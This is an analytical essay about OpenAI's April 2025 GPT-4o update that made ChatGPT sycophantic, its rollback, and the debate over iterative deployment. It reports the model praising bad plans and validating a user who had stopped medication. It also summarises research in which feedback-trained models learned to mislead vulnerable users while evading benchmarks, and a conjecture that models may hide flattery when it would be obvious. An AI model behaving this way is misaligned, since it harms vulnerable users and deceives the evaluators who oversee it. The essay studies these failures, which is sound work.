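# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update and its rollback as evidence on iterative deployment

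## What happened in April 2025, and what iterative deployment means

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Over the following weekend, users posted many examples of it praising foolish plans and agreeing with alarming ones. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

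The episode lasted about five days. It matters to debates about AI safety because OpenAI argues that frequent releases make AI safer. The company calls this policy iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using what it learns from real use to correct the next step. The April update was one such step. It went wrong, OpenAI reversed it, and the date of each stage is on record.

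### The policy

OpenAI gave an early statement of the idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and that what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice, so a developer who tries to plan everything in advance will plan badly. It argued for deploying weaker systems first, gaining experience of running them, and adjusting, which it called "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Gradual change would also give people and governments time to see what is happening and to regulate AI while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI added that it would "significantly change" its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

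Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* called the policy a "principle of iterative deployment" and contrasted it with a view the company said it had given up. On the old view, AGI would arrive in one jump, nobody could learn much about it from earlier systems, and the only sensible way to prepare was to treat those systems with more caution than their capabilities called for. OpenAI's example was its handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it first withheld for fear of misuse. On the new view, AGI is one point in a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and a developer learns how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

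The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed the history, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, iterative deployment can be slow and staged as well as quick, and the principle does not by itself determine how often a company should release models.

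The safety argument needs three premises, which neither text lists. Each step must be small enough that a fault in it does limited harm. Faults must appear in use, where the people who can fix them will see them. The company must also be able to reverse a faulty step.

OpenAI stated the first two more or less outright, in its talk of "incremental steps" and of learning about threats from real-world use. The third it mostly took for granted. The nearest it came in 2023 was to say that it wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right", and that the world needed public standards for when a developer should "pull a model from production use". The assumption is a natural one for a product like ChatGPT, which runs on servers under OpenAI's control: the company can swap the model behind it without asking anyone to install or return anything. (A developer that publishes a model's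 weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has no such power over the copies.)

Both statements are mainly about large steps from one generation of AI to the next, whereas the April update changed a model already in use. But the principle also applies to these smaller updates. When the 2023 essay came out, TechTalks' *OpenAI's AGI strategy* (2023) interpreted the "feedback loop" as constantly gathering feedback and regularly updating the models, and added that OpenAI had nearly perfected this.

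### How the default model changes under one name

GPT-4o entered ChatGPT in May 2024. By the following April, the menu offered six other models, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), but GPT-4o was the default for users who didn't choose one. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o while replacing the model through what it calls "mainline updates". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the rollback, OpenAI counted five major mainline updates since the launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

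OpenAI's public log, *Model Release Notes*, has six entries for general updates to GPT-4o in that period, dated 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. OpenAI did not say which five it counted. The updates were usually about two months apart, and users often learned little about what had changed. In the August entry, OpenAI admitted that it would have liked to tell users exactly how the answers differed but did not yet have good methods for measuring and describing the differences. In March, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that a seemingly significant upgrade had arrived with release notes the length of a tweet.

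OpenAI redoes the post-training in each update. It starts from a pre-trained base model, which has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, in two stages as OpenAI described it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal answers written by humans or existing AI systems. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure, for instance, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The relative weights of the signals shape the character of the finished model.

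For most updates, OpenAI's engineers try many small adjustments to this process separately, combine the ones that look good into one model, and evaluate that model for launch.

OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's behavior much more quickly, without retraining the model, by rewriting the system prompt. This is a block of written instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users do not normally see.

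The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and all this work is supposed to meet that standard. The version in force when the April update was released was dated 11 April, two weeks earlier, and had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). It says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On factual questions, the substance of an answer should not change with the user's phrasing or the opinion they reveal. On matters of taste, and when users ask for a critique of their own work, the assistant should behave like a "firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise". In one worked example, the user has written a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. An answer that only admires the poem counts as a violation because it does not mention that the poem lacks the traditional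 pattern of five, seven and five syllables. By this standard, an answer can be sycophantic merely because it leaves out a criticism, and the updated model was giving sycophantic answers within hours of its release.

### The release and the complaints

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X, "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality". That day's release notes list better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", intended to make it more proactive. There were no new benchmark scores. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the improvements were hard to quantify. Inside the company the new version was called HH, according to *What OpenAI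 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times reconstruction of the episode based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

The first complaint to reach Altman came the same day. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that a user wrote on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and that Altman agreed and said he would fix it. By Saturday he had conceded that GPT-4o "glazes too much", internet slang for laying on praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

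Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots of the model's answers on X and Reddit. The most famous comic example was a response to a business plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the response, in which ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius", praised the user's instinct for balancing absurdity against risk, and said the product was really a feeling. The user summarized the response as advice to put $30,000 into the plan.

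Other replies were dangerous. In an exchange that VentureBeat printed in full, the user claims to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who "made the radio signals come through the walls". A doctor would read that as a likely psychotic episode. ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust, said "good for you for standing up for yourself", and assured them that they were not alone. It did not suggest seeing a doctor or question the claim about the signals. The message was a test posted by an account that collects examples of AI going wrong, and it seems no real patient wrote it. But Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a Reddit user who said they got a similar response after deciding to come off medication ("I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey"). OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

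Most of the flattery was probably more mundane than either of these. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) wrote that when she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and said she had "great instincts". She wrote that she enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Flattery like this does less obvious harm, since users may never find out that they were flattered.

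Screenshots are poor evidence of how often a model does something. People share the worst ones, and several of the best-known prompts were designed to provoke a bad answer. One user asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest and most impressive people alive and got an unqualified yes. The reporter whose article ran in The Star asked the same question and got a milder compliment, though OpenAI may already have applied its first fix by then. But the behaviour itself is not in dispute, and OpenAI's own description of it went further than many of the complaints. The company wrote on 2 May that, besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

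OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a short explanation published on 29 April, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure includes users of every model, so it is an upper limit on how many people encountered the April update, not an estimate. But GPT-4o was the default model, and the update had reached all of ChatGPT by Friday 25 April. Even a small fraction of 500 million users would have had a very large number of conversations with it.

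### The withdrawal

OpenAI monitored usage data, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and says that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That evening, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although parts of it were very good. His wording covers at least one update before the April one. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* puts the post about 48 hours after his announcement. Altman said fixes would follow, some that day and some during the week.

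OpenAI's first fix, late that Sunday night, 27 April, was a change to the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared the old and new versions using copies from a user who specialises in coaxing hidden instructions out of chatbots. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one called for warmth with honesty and included the instruction "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." In a later correction, Willison reported that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause of the sycophancy, and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the company could replace the model. The old wording had seemed a likely cause, especially after Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system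 message that had "unintended behavior effects".

The system prompt change could only be a stopgap. In a Reddit Q&A just after the rollback, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's model behaviour team, said that system prompts can set a tone but are too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, for which OpenAI relies on training (VentureBeat, 2025). To remove the sycophancy that training had introduced, the company had to take the trained model out of service.

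OpenAI decided on Sunday to roll back the update and started on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today", in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT then ran on what OpenAI called an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was the late March version, which staff called GG.

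OpenAI published two explanations. In a statement of about a page on 29 April, it acknowledged that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable", blamed too much weight on short-term feedback, and promised more personalisation. Willison found this statement "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second, published on 2 May, as close to a good engineering postmortem, the report a software company writes after an outage. It described how OpenAI trains and reviews updates, gave a timeline of the rollout and its reversal, and conceded that some of the company's own testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off. Much of what outsiders know about what happened inside the company comes from that document, and most of the rest comes from interviews in the New York Times seven months later. OpenAI is therefore the main source on its own conduct, and the employees who spoke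 to the newspaper gave a more critical account of a few points, including how the company weighed its testers' doubts.

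## The two readings of the episode, and where they part

Nobody seriously disputes the outline of the episode, but people disagree about how to interpret it. OpenAI's leaders have described it as their release policy working as intended, while critics say the company skipped a test and left the public to discover the problem.

### The case that the policy worked

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, made the fullest version of this case on the company's own podcast on 1 July, two months after the rollback (OpenAI, 2025). They began with the night before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. As Chen remembered it, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Staff were still unsure whether to launch. They did, and Turley said that by the fourth day he thought the product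 would change the world. Chen's explanation was that people who build a model get used to it so fast that they can no longer see it as an outsider would. Turley took the story as a reminder of "how wrong we all are when it comes to AI", and said this was why frequent contact with reality mattered so much.

Turley's smaller example was that ChatGPT launched without a conversation history, which was the first feature users asked for. He was also glad that the team had not held the model back for another two weeks of training, because they learned so much from users in that time.

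Chen referred to iterative deployment by name. He said people don't agree on how capable a model must be to be useful, so there is no obvious point to wait for before release. Feedback from use, he said, had become part of how the company makes models safer as well as better. Staff can debate how people will respond to a model, but he thought nothing could replace releasing it and watching. He added, "If you need to revert something, that's fine."

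Turley compared OpenAI's early model releases to hardware launches. They were rare and expensive, took long preparation, and had to be right because the company didn't plan to change the product afterwards. Since ChatGPT, he said, the work had become more like software. OpenAI updates its models often, at a steady pace the world can adapt to, and withdraws what doesn't work. Turley said this lowers the stakes and makes the process more empirical.

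When the host raised sycophancy, both men treated it as an example of iterative deployment. Chen explained that training on thumbs-up ratings can produce flattery if the company balances those ratings badly against other signals. He said that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and many ordinary users had not noticed it, but OpenAI had caught it fairly early and treated it with appropriate seriousness. Turley called the episode a good learning experience and said he was "proud of how we acted on it".

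Neither man said much about the limits of testing, but OpenAI had discussed them in its post of 2 May, under the heading "Our evals won't catch everything". The company tests extensively before launch for severe dangers it already knows about, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It expects to learn about subtle or new problems, such as a shift in tone, from real use, and it accepts that its tests will sometimes lag behind. In a good example of such learning, OpenAI found that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen even a year earlier. Laboratory tests of the model would miss this because the change was in users' behaviour.

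Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Some faults depend on how millions of people use a model, so no company can find all of them before release.
2. Real use exposes such faults quickly, because some users notice even subtle changes and say so.
3. A company that runs the model on its own servers can take a faulty version back within days.
4. Longer waits between releases cost the company feedback and raise the stakes of each release.
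5. In April 2025 a subtle fault got past OpenAI's tests, a few users flagged it, and the company intercepted it early.

Therefore the episode shows frequent, reversible updates working as they should.

Some outsiders accept parts of this. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (Jessica, 2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, is mostly critical of OpenAI but concedes that hindsight makes the fault look easier to foresee than it was. Predicting how a change of tone will affect people is harder than predicting what they might do with dangerous information. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an item in an AI newsletter, concluded that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, is "an iterative process". That claim is weaker than Chen's, because a company can go through many versions of a model without releasing each of them to everyone.

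This argument relies heavily on an analogy with software. Programmers have two practical reasons to release often. If little has changed since the last version, they have less to search when something breaks, and if they can return to that version quickly, a mistake does little harm. Both reasons depend on being able to tell when something has broken. A program that crashes produces an error message, but a model that flatters people pleases users, at least for a while, and some of them press the thumbs-up button. The company's usual measurements can then record the fault as an improvement, and the results of OpenAI's small trial before the launch did favour the new model. The analogy is better on reversal, since OpenAI restored the old model in about a day. Even there, repairing what a faulty program did is usually easier than undoing the effects of advice that someone has already acted on.

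A company that can easily reverse a release also has less reason to delay it when its staff have doubts. It is only a guess that this played any part in April, since OpenAI's account of the decision to launch does not mention ease of reversal. But anyone who defends the policy because releases are easy to reverse also needs to explain what keeps the company careful before it releases a model.

### The case that the public was the test

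Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, made the opposite case. The day before the rollback, he told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", and he pointed to the section on sycophancy in the Model Spec. He saw this as a failure of control, because OpenAI had written down how it wanted the model to behave, then trained and released one that behaved differently.

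Adler's complaint became more specific after OpenAI admitted that its release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that the company "hadn't run the right tests" and so didn't know that its model was acting against the company's goals. That September, he discussed the state of AI testing on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and the law (Frazier and Adler, 2025). He said that running the free sycophancy tests Anthropic had published in 2023 took him about an hour and cost perhaps 20 cents.

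That price covers only running a ready-made test on a finished model. Whether the test would have caught the fault is a separate question, which Adler raises himself. But expense is a very poor excuse for not running it. Adler's own conclusion was about incentives. Companies neglect even cheap precautions against risks they say they care about, he argues, so he does not want to leave the matter to them.

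Turley compares models to software, while Adler compares them to cars. Carmakers in the United States have standard tests, Adler told Frazier, such as driving a car into a wall at 35 miles per hour. He said some AI companies do the equivalent of hitting the wall at 10 miles per hour and declaring the car safe, or decline to test whether it rolls over because they have no evidence that it does. Adler was talking about dangerous capabilities in general here, and sycophancy was only one of his examples elsewhere in the conversation. Turley treats an early release as a low-risk way to learn because the company can take it back, whereas Adler is concerned about the people exposed to a model before that happens.

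Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former US federal technology officials wrote that July, concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. Its best evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, in which the company concedes that it had no evaluation for sycophancy and that some testers had doubts. Other parts are weaker, such as its use of McLaughlin's remark about the system message, an explanation that OpenAI later discounted.

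The brief also places the update in a longer history of OpenAI reducing its safety work. In May 2024 the company dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. On 10 April 2025, two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Five days later, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment. These events make haste more believable, but the brief does not connect them to the review of this update.

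The brief's open questions are more telling. Georgetown Law asks who approved the release, what results an update must achieve to pass, and how the company checked that its repairs had worked. It also asks how OpenAI told users of the April update that the model had been validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. In an ordinary product trial, participants know they are taking part and can expect to hear if the product turns out to be faulty. Georgetown Law also found no sign of independent verification. Three months after the rollback, it wrote, outsiders had only OpenAI's high-level summaries of its fixes.

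The test was missing because OpenAI had treated help with weapons and cyberattacks as a safety issue that could stop a launch, and a model's personality as less pressing. Jessica calls this separation naive and outdated, because people already knew that language models can persuade users of falsehoods and that a small change in a complex system can have large effects. She wonders whether OpenAI overlooked the danger partly because it preferred to think of its models as superhuman reasoners, and emotional support did not fit that image.

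Other critics objected to OpenAI's whole approach to testing. They argued that the company tests for faults someone has already identified, while a model can go wrong in ways nobody has identified. The natural safeguard is hands-on testing, in which staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves, because people can sense that something is wrong before they can say what. In April some testers did sense that something was wrong, but the company launched the update anyway. Some critics therefore wanted these testers to hold a veto, so that if they collectively felt something was off, the company would at least have to find out what it was before launching.

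A veto might have stopped the April update, but it might also stop a number of updates with little wrong with them. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how companies train language models, points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that odd-seeming models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to work out what is odd about them. Testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. Lambert thinks researchers are temperamentally inclined to trust measurements over hunches. Jessica, too, doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable, or that they reliably indicate how risky an update is.

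The critics' argument, in the same form, is this:

1. OpenAI knew about this kind of fault in advance. Its Model Spec forbade sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.
2. Free tests for sycophancy had existed since 2023, and OpenAI required no such test before release.
3. Some of the staff who tried the model sensed a problem, and the company overruled them.
4. That left ordinary users to find the fault, including people in a fragile state of mind, and nobody had told them they were testing anything.
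5. Putting the old model back does not undo what the new one has already told people.

Therefore the episode shows a failure before release, and the speed of the reversal does not turn it into a success.

Much of this is compatible with what Chen and Turley said, since a company can release an update carelessly on Thursday and still respond admirably quickly on Sunday. The two readings conflict over whether OpenAI could reasonably have been expected to find this fault before release. If it could, Chen's point that real use has no substitute may be true in general without justifying the April update. If it could not, the evaluation Adler wanted would have produced a reassuring score and changed nothing.

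Adler has a further reason to distrust correction through use. He told Goldman that a company trying to train its model not to be sycophantic can "instead teach it 'don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious'". If that happens, each round of complaints and repairs removes only the flattery that users recognise, which looks like steady progress from the outside. Adler offered this as a possibility and gave no evidence that it had happened to GPT-4o. The same article quotes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who studies the trustworthiness of AI systems, saying that small improvements are possible but that dealing fully with sycophancy would take substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. On that view, a rollback removes the excess sycophancy without addressing its cause.

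### Do the critics want fewer updates?

Few of these critics challenge iterative deployment by name. The phrase does not appear in the Georgetown Law brief, Jessica's post or the conversation between Frazier and Adler, although all three discuss a step in that policy that went wrong. The critics want each release to meet stricter conditions, such as better tests, more say for the people who try the model first and some way for outsiders to verify the company's claims. They do not argue that OpenAI should update ChatGPT less often.

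Adler comes closest to asking for a slower pace. He told Frazier that AI companies increasingly release systems to the public within a few days of having them ready, and that some worthwhile tests take longer. He suggested a norm of waiting at least a few weeks, but he doubts that one company can adopt it alone, since its competitors would use the time to catch up or get ahead.

Delaying each update in this way is different from releasing updates less often. OpenAI's updates were about two months apart, so it could have held every one for three weeks and still released the same number in a year. The delay would have lost OpenAI three weeks of feedback each time, which Chen regards as a real drawback, but it would not have made the updates rarer or larger.

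This suggests a position between the two readings, in which frequent updates are acceptable and use will reveal faults that tests miss, but the standard OpenAI applied before releasing the April update was inadequate. On this view, how often the company releases updates matters much less than what it requires of each one.

Lambert, writing two days after OpenAI's second explanation, thought the company had handled the response very well. He rejected a suspicion, common among AI people he respects, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the backlash. He thought it was an error in training and evaluation, in which OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended its tests. That diagnosis is compatible with frequent updates as long as testing keeps up with the changes, but not with treating any update as routine. Lambert wrote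 that OpenAI must take any change to a model "very, very seriously".

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* attributes the problem to how companies choose between versions. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The essay argues that companies that pick updates this way will implicitly favour models that keep users coming back, and it proposes measuring whether models retain users by means other than being helpful. Turley had offered retention as a reassurance on the OpenAI podcast, saying that OpenAI does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT but does care whether they return after three months, because that is a sign of value. It often is, but people also return to those who flatter them. Frequency matters somewhat, because a company that selects more often moves further in whatever direction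 it is selecting, but a company that chose only once a year would still choose badly if it used the wrong measure.

OpenAI came close to this middle position in its post of 2 May. It conceded most of what the critics said about April. It called the launch "the wrong call" and said that faults of personality and behaviour should be enough to stop a release, and that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. But it kept its policy, saying nothing about releasing updates less often and still claiming that real use finds problems that tests miss.

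The podcast two months later does not fit well with that post. When Chen and Turley discussed the episode, neither mentioned the testers' doubts or the missing evaluation. And if no launch is small, it is harder to see how frequent launches lower the stakes. The podcast is limited evidence, since the exchange about sycophancy took about four minutes of a friendly conversation, and a remark in an interview is not a policy. Still, someone who had heard only the podcast would think the lesson of April was to respond quickly, while the post is mostly about what the company should have done before the launch.

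Jessica raises a difficulty for the middle position. Whenever a company adds a new kind of feedback to the training, something unrelated may shift. She asks whether the company must then survey the model's entire behaviour again for new risks, in what she calls a game of whack-a-mole. If it must, every update requires a large fixed amount of testing, which gives the company a good reason to make fewer updates, so strict conditions would also limit frequency. She also asks whether the standards themselves will keep changing as people find new uses for the models. If they do, no survey would ever be complete and some faulty updates would be inevitable. Chen could agree with that last point and take it as an argument for releasing early. Jessica, however, worries that people may be poor judges of what is good for them, which would make their feedback a doubtful way to find out what went wrong.

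### The points in dispute

The two readings differ partly on the facts and partly on what words like "small" and "reversible" should mean for a model that talks to people.

1. How small was the April update? OpenAI had expected users to find it fairly subtle. But one can measure a step by how much the engineers altered, by how differently the model then behaves, or by how many people it reaches, and the three need not agree.
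2. Could tests before the launch have stopped it? A test that nobody ran and a warning that nobody heeded are different failures. The defence that no company can foresee everything covers neither of them unless the fault was truly hard to detect.
3. Who noticed the fault, how soon, and what would people miss by relying on such reports? Chen's remark that only a small fraction of power users flagged it can support either side. It may mean that alert users catch subtle faults early, or that most people can live with a fault without recognising it.
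4. What did the rollback restore? OpenAI could put back an earlier model, but that helps only as far as the earlier model was sound. There is also the matter of whether "reversible" describes the software alone or the effects on its users as well.
5. Would fewer, larger releases have done better? Turley compares frequent updates with rare, expensive launches. The critics compare the April update with the same update after proper testing. These are different alternatives, and a policy can beat one of them and lose to the other.
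6. What did OpenAI change afterwards? The case for iterative deployment depends on what the company did with the lesson. A promise made within a week of the rollback is weaker evidence of learning than a later release that OpenAI held back.

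## How several small changes added up to a large one

The safety argument for iterative deployment depends on each step being small, and the April update looked small. OpenAI produced it by the same process as earlier updates and later explained that it had made no special effort to announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. But the updated model behaved very differently from the one it replaced.

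### OpenAI's diagnosis

The April update combined several candidate improvements to post-training. OpenAI named three, which concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The post does not explain what the primary signal measures. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons probably amplified the shift. The company had also seen cases where memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The post does not explain how fresher data could have contributed.

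OpenAI called this diagnosis an "early assessment". Engineers usually check such a diagnosis with an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one of the changes and see whether the fault goes away. OpenAI did not publish an ablation or disclose the weights of the signals. The diagnosis is therefore the informed opinion of people who could inspect the training, and outsiders can judge only whether the mechanism is plausible.

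A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so Lambert inferred that OpenAI had probably trained a different kind of reward model, one that predicts whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He suspects this model was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that training could keep raising the predicted approval long after the answers had stopped improving. He wrote that when training has several rewards to raise, it raises whichever is simplest.

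### A worked example

An invented example shows how two harmless changes can make a harmful one. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training scores each possible reply like this:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user approval

Here w is the weight on approval, between 0 and 1, and the primary signal has weight 1 − w. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply's reward is then 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering reply earns the higher reward once w exceeds 1/3.

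Suppose w starts at zero and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2 to it. The candid reply still wins with either change alone, 0.74 to 0.66, but loses with both, 0.68 to 0.72.

The effects of the two changes add together. Each takes 0.12 off the candid reply's lead of 0.20, so either change alone leaves that reply ahead by 0.08, but both together put it behind by 0.04. If a test records only which reply wins, each change will pass separately. Measuring the lead would show that either change alone cuts it by more than half.

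How abruptly the model's behaviour changes depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β stands for the strength of the push. If the model in the invented example starts out equally likely to give either reply, their formula yields these shares of flattering replies:

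| Weight on approval (w) | Candid reward | Flattering reward | Flattering share, weak push (β = 5) | Flattering share, strong push (β = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neither change) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 (one change) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.4 (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 55% | 88% |

When the push is weak, flattery grows steadily, and a tester could see the trend after one change. But a model under a strong push hardly ever flatters after one change alone, and flatters most of the time after both.

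The tipping point equals the candid reply's lead on the primary score, divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead on approval. It depends only on the ratio of the two leads, so leads of 0.02 and 0.04 give the same threshold of 1/3 as leads of 0.2 and 0.4. Even a slight preference for flattery in the approval signal therefore matters where the primary signal barely distinguishes the two replies. This is probably the case for questions without a right answer, such as whether a plan is brilliant or a decision brave. A single reward mix could then leave a model accurate at mathematics but hopeless as a critic, which would fit the complaints in April.

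The real mix had more than two signals, and memory and fresher data aren't weights in a formula. The example explains how changes that pass separately could fail together, but it can't show that this happened.

### What people approve of

The example also assumes that users approve more of the flattering reply. Researchers had evidence for this well before OpenAI added the thumbs signal. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features,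 although people also favoured truthful answers.

In a second experiment, the team at Anthropic tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, each stated by an imaginary user. A preference model predicts which answer people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. This one ranked a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually ranked higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it ranked lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a similar preference model.

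Later experiments support this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, both when they judged hypothetical situations and when they talked to a model live.

But agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets of human choices. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, as a share of all comparisons. The gap was 10.6 points in the crowdworker data that Sharma's team had used, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where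 the user deserved agreement.

This weakens the claim that people simply like flattery, though it is less reassuring for OpenAI than the averages suggest. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading system marked as invalid, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment. ChatGPT's buttons resemble Chatbot Arena in that the person pressing them also wrote the question, which is probably the most important similarity.

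Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to mark down an answer that corrects it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested much the same in a remark that Lambert quotes, and called the question understudied. The contrast between the datasets only weakly supports the conjecture, because they also differ in who was recruited and what those people were asked to judge.

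### What training on approval does

Preference data that favors agreement does not necessarily produce a sycophantic model. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. Other kinds decreased when they had a model write up to 32 answers and kept the one that the preference model scored highest.

Shapira and colleagues found a reason for such mixed results. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the best-scoring answer from larger batches made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest. An average over all prompts can therefore look good while the model becomes more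 sycophantic on a large minority of them.

Those experiments used general ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, as OpenAI later did. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them.

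The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded bad advice to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and mislead them, while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard sycophancy benchmarks barely changed. However, other language models played all the users, and the researchers designed the feedback to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such feedback, but doesn't measure how much of it a real product receives.

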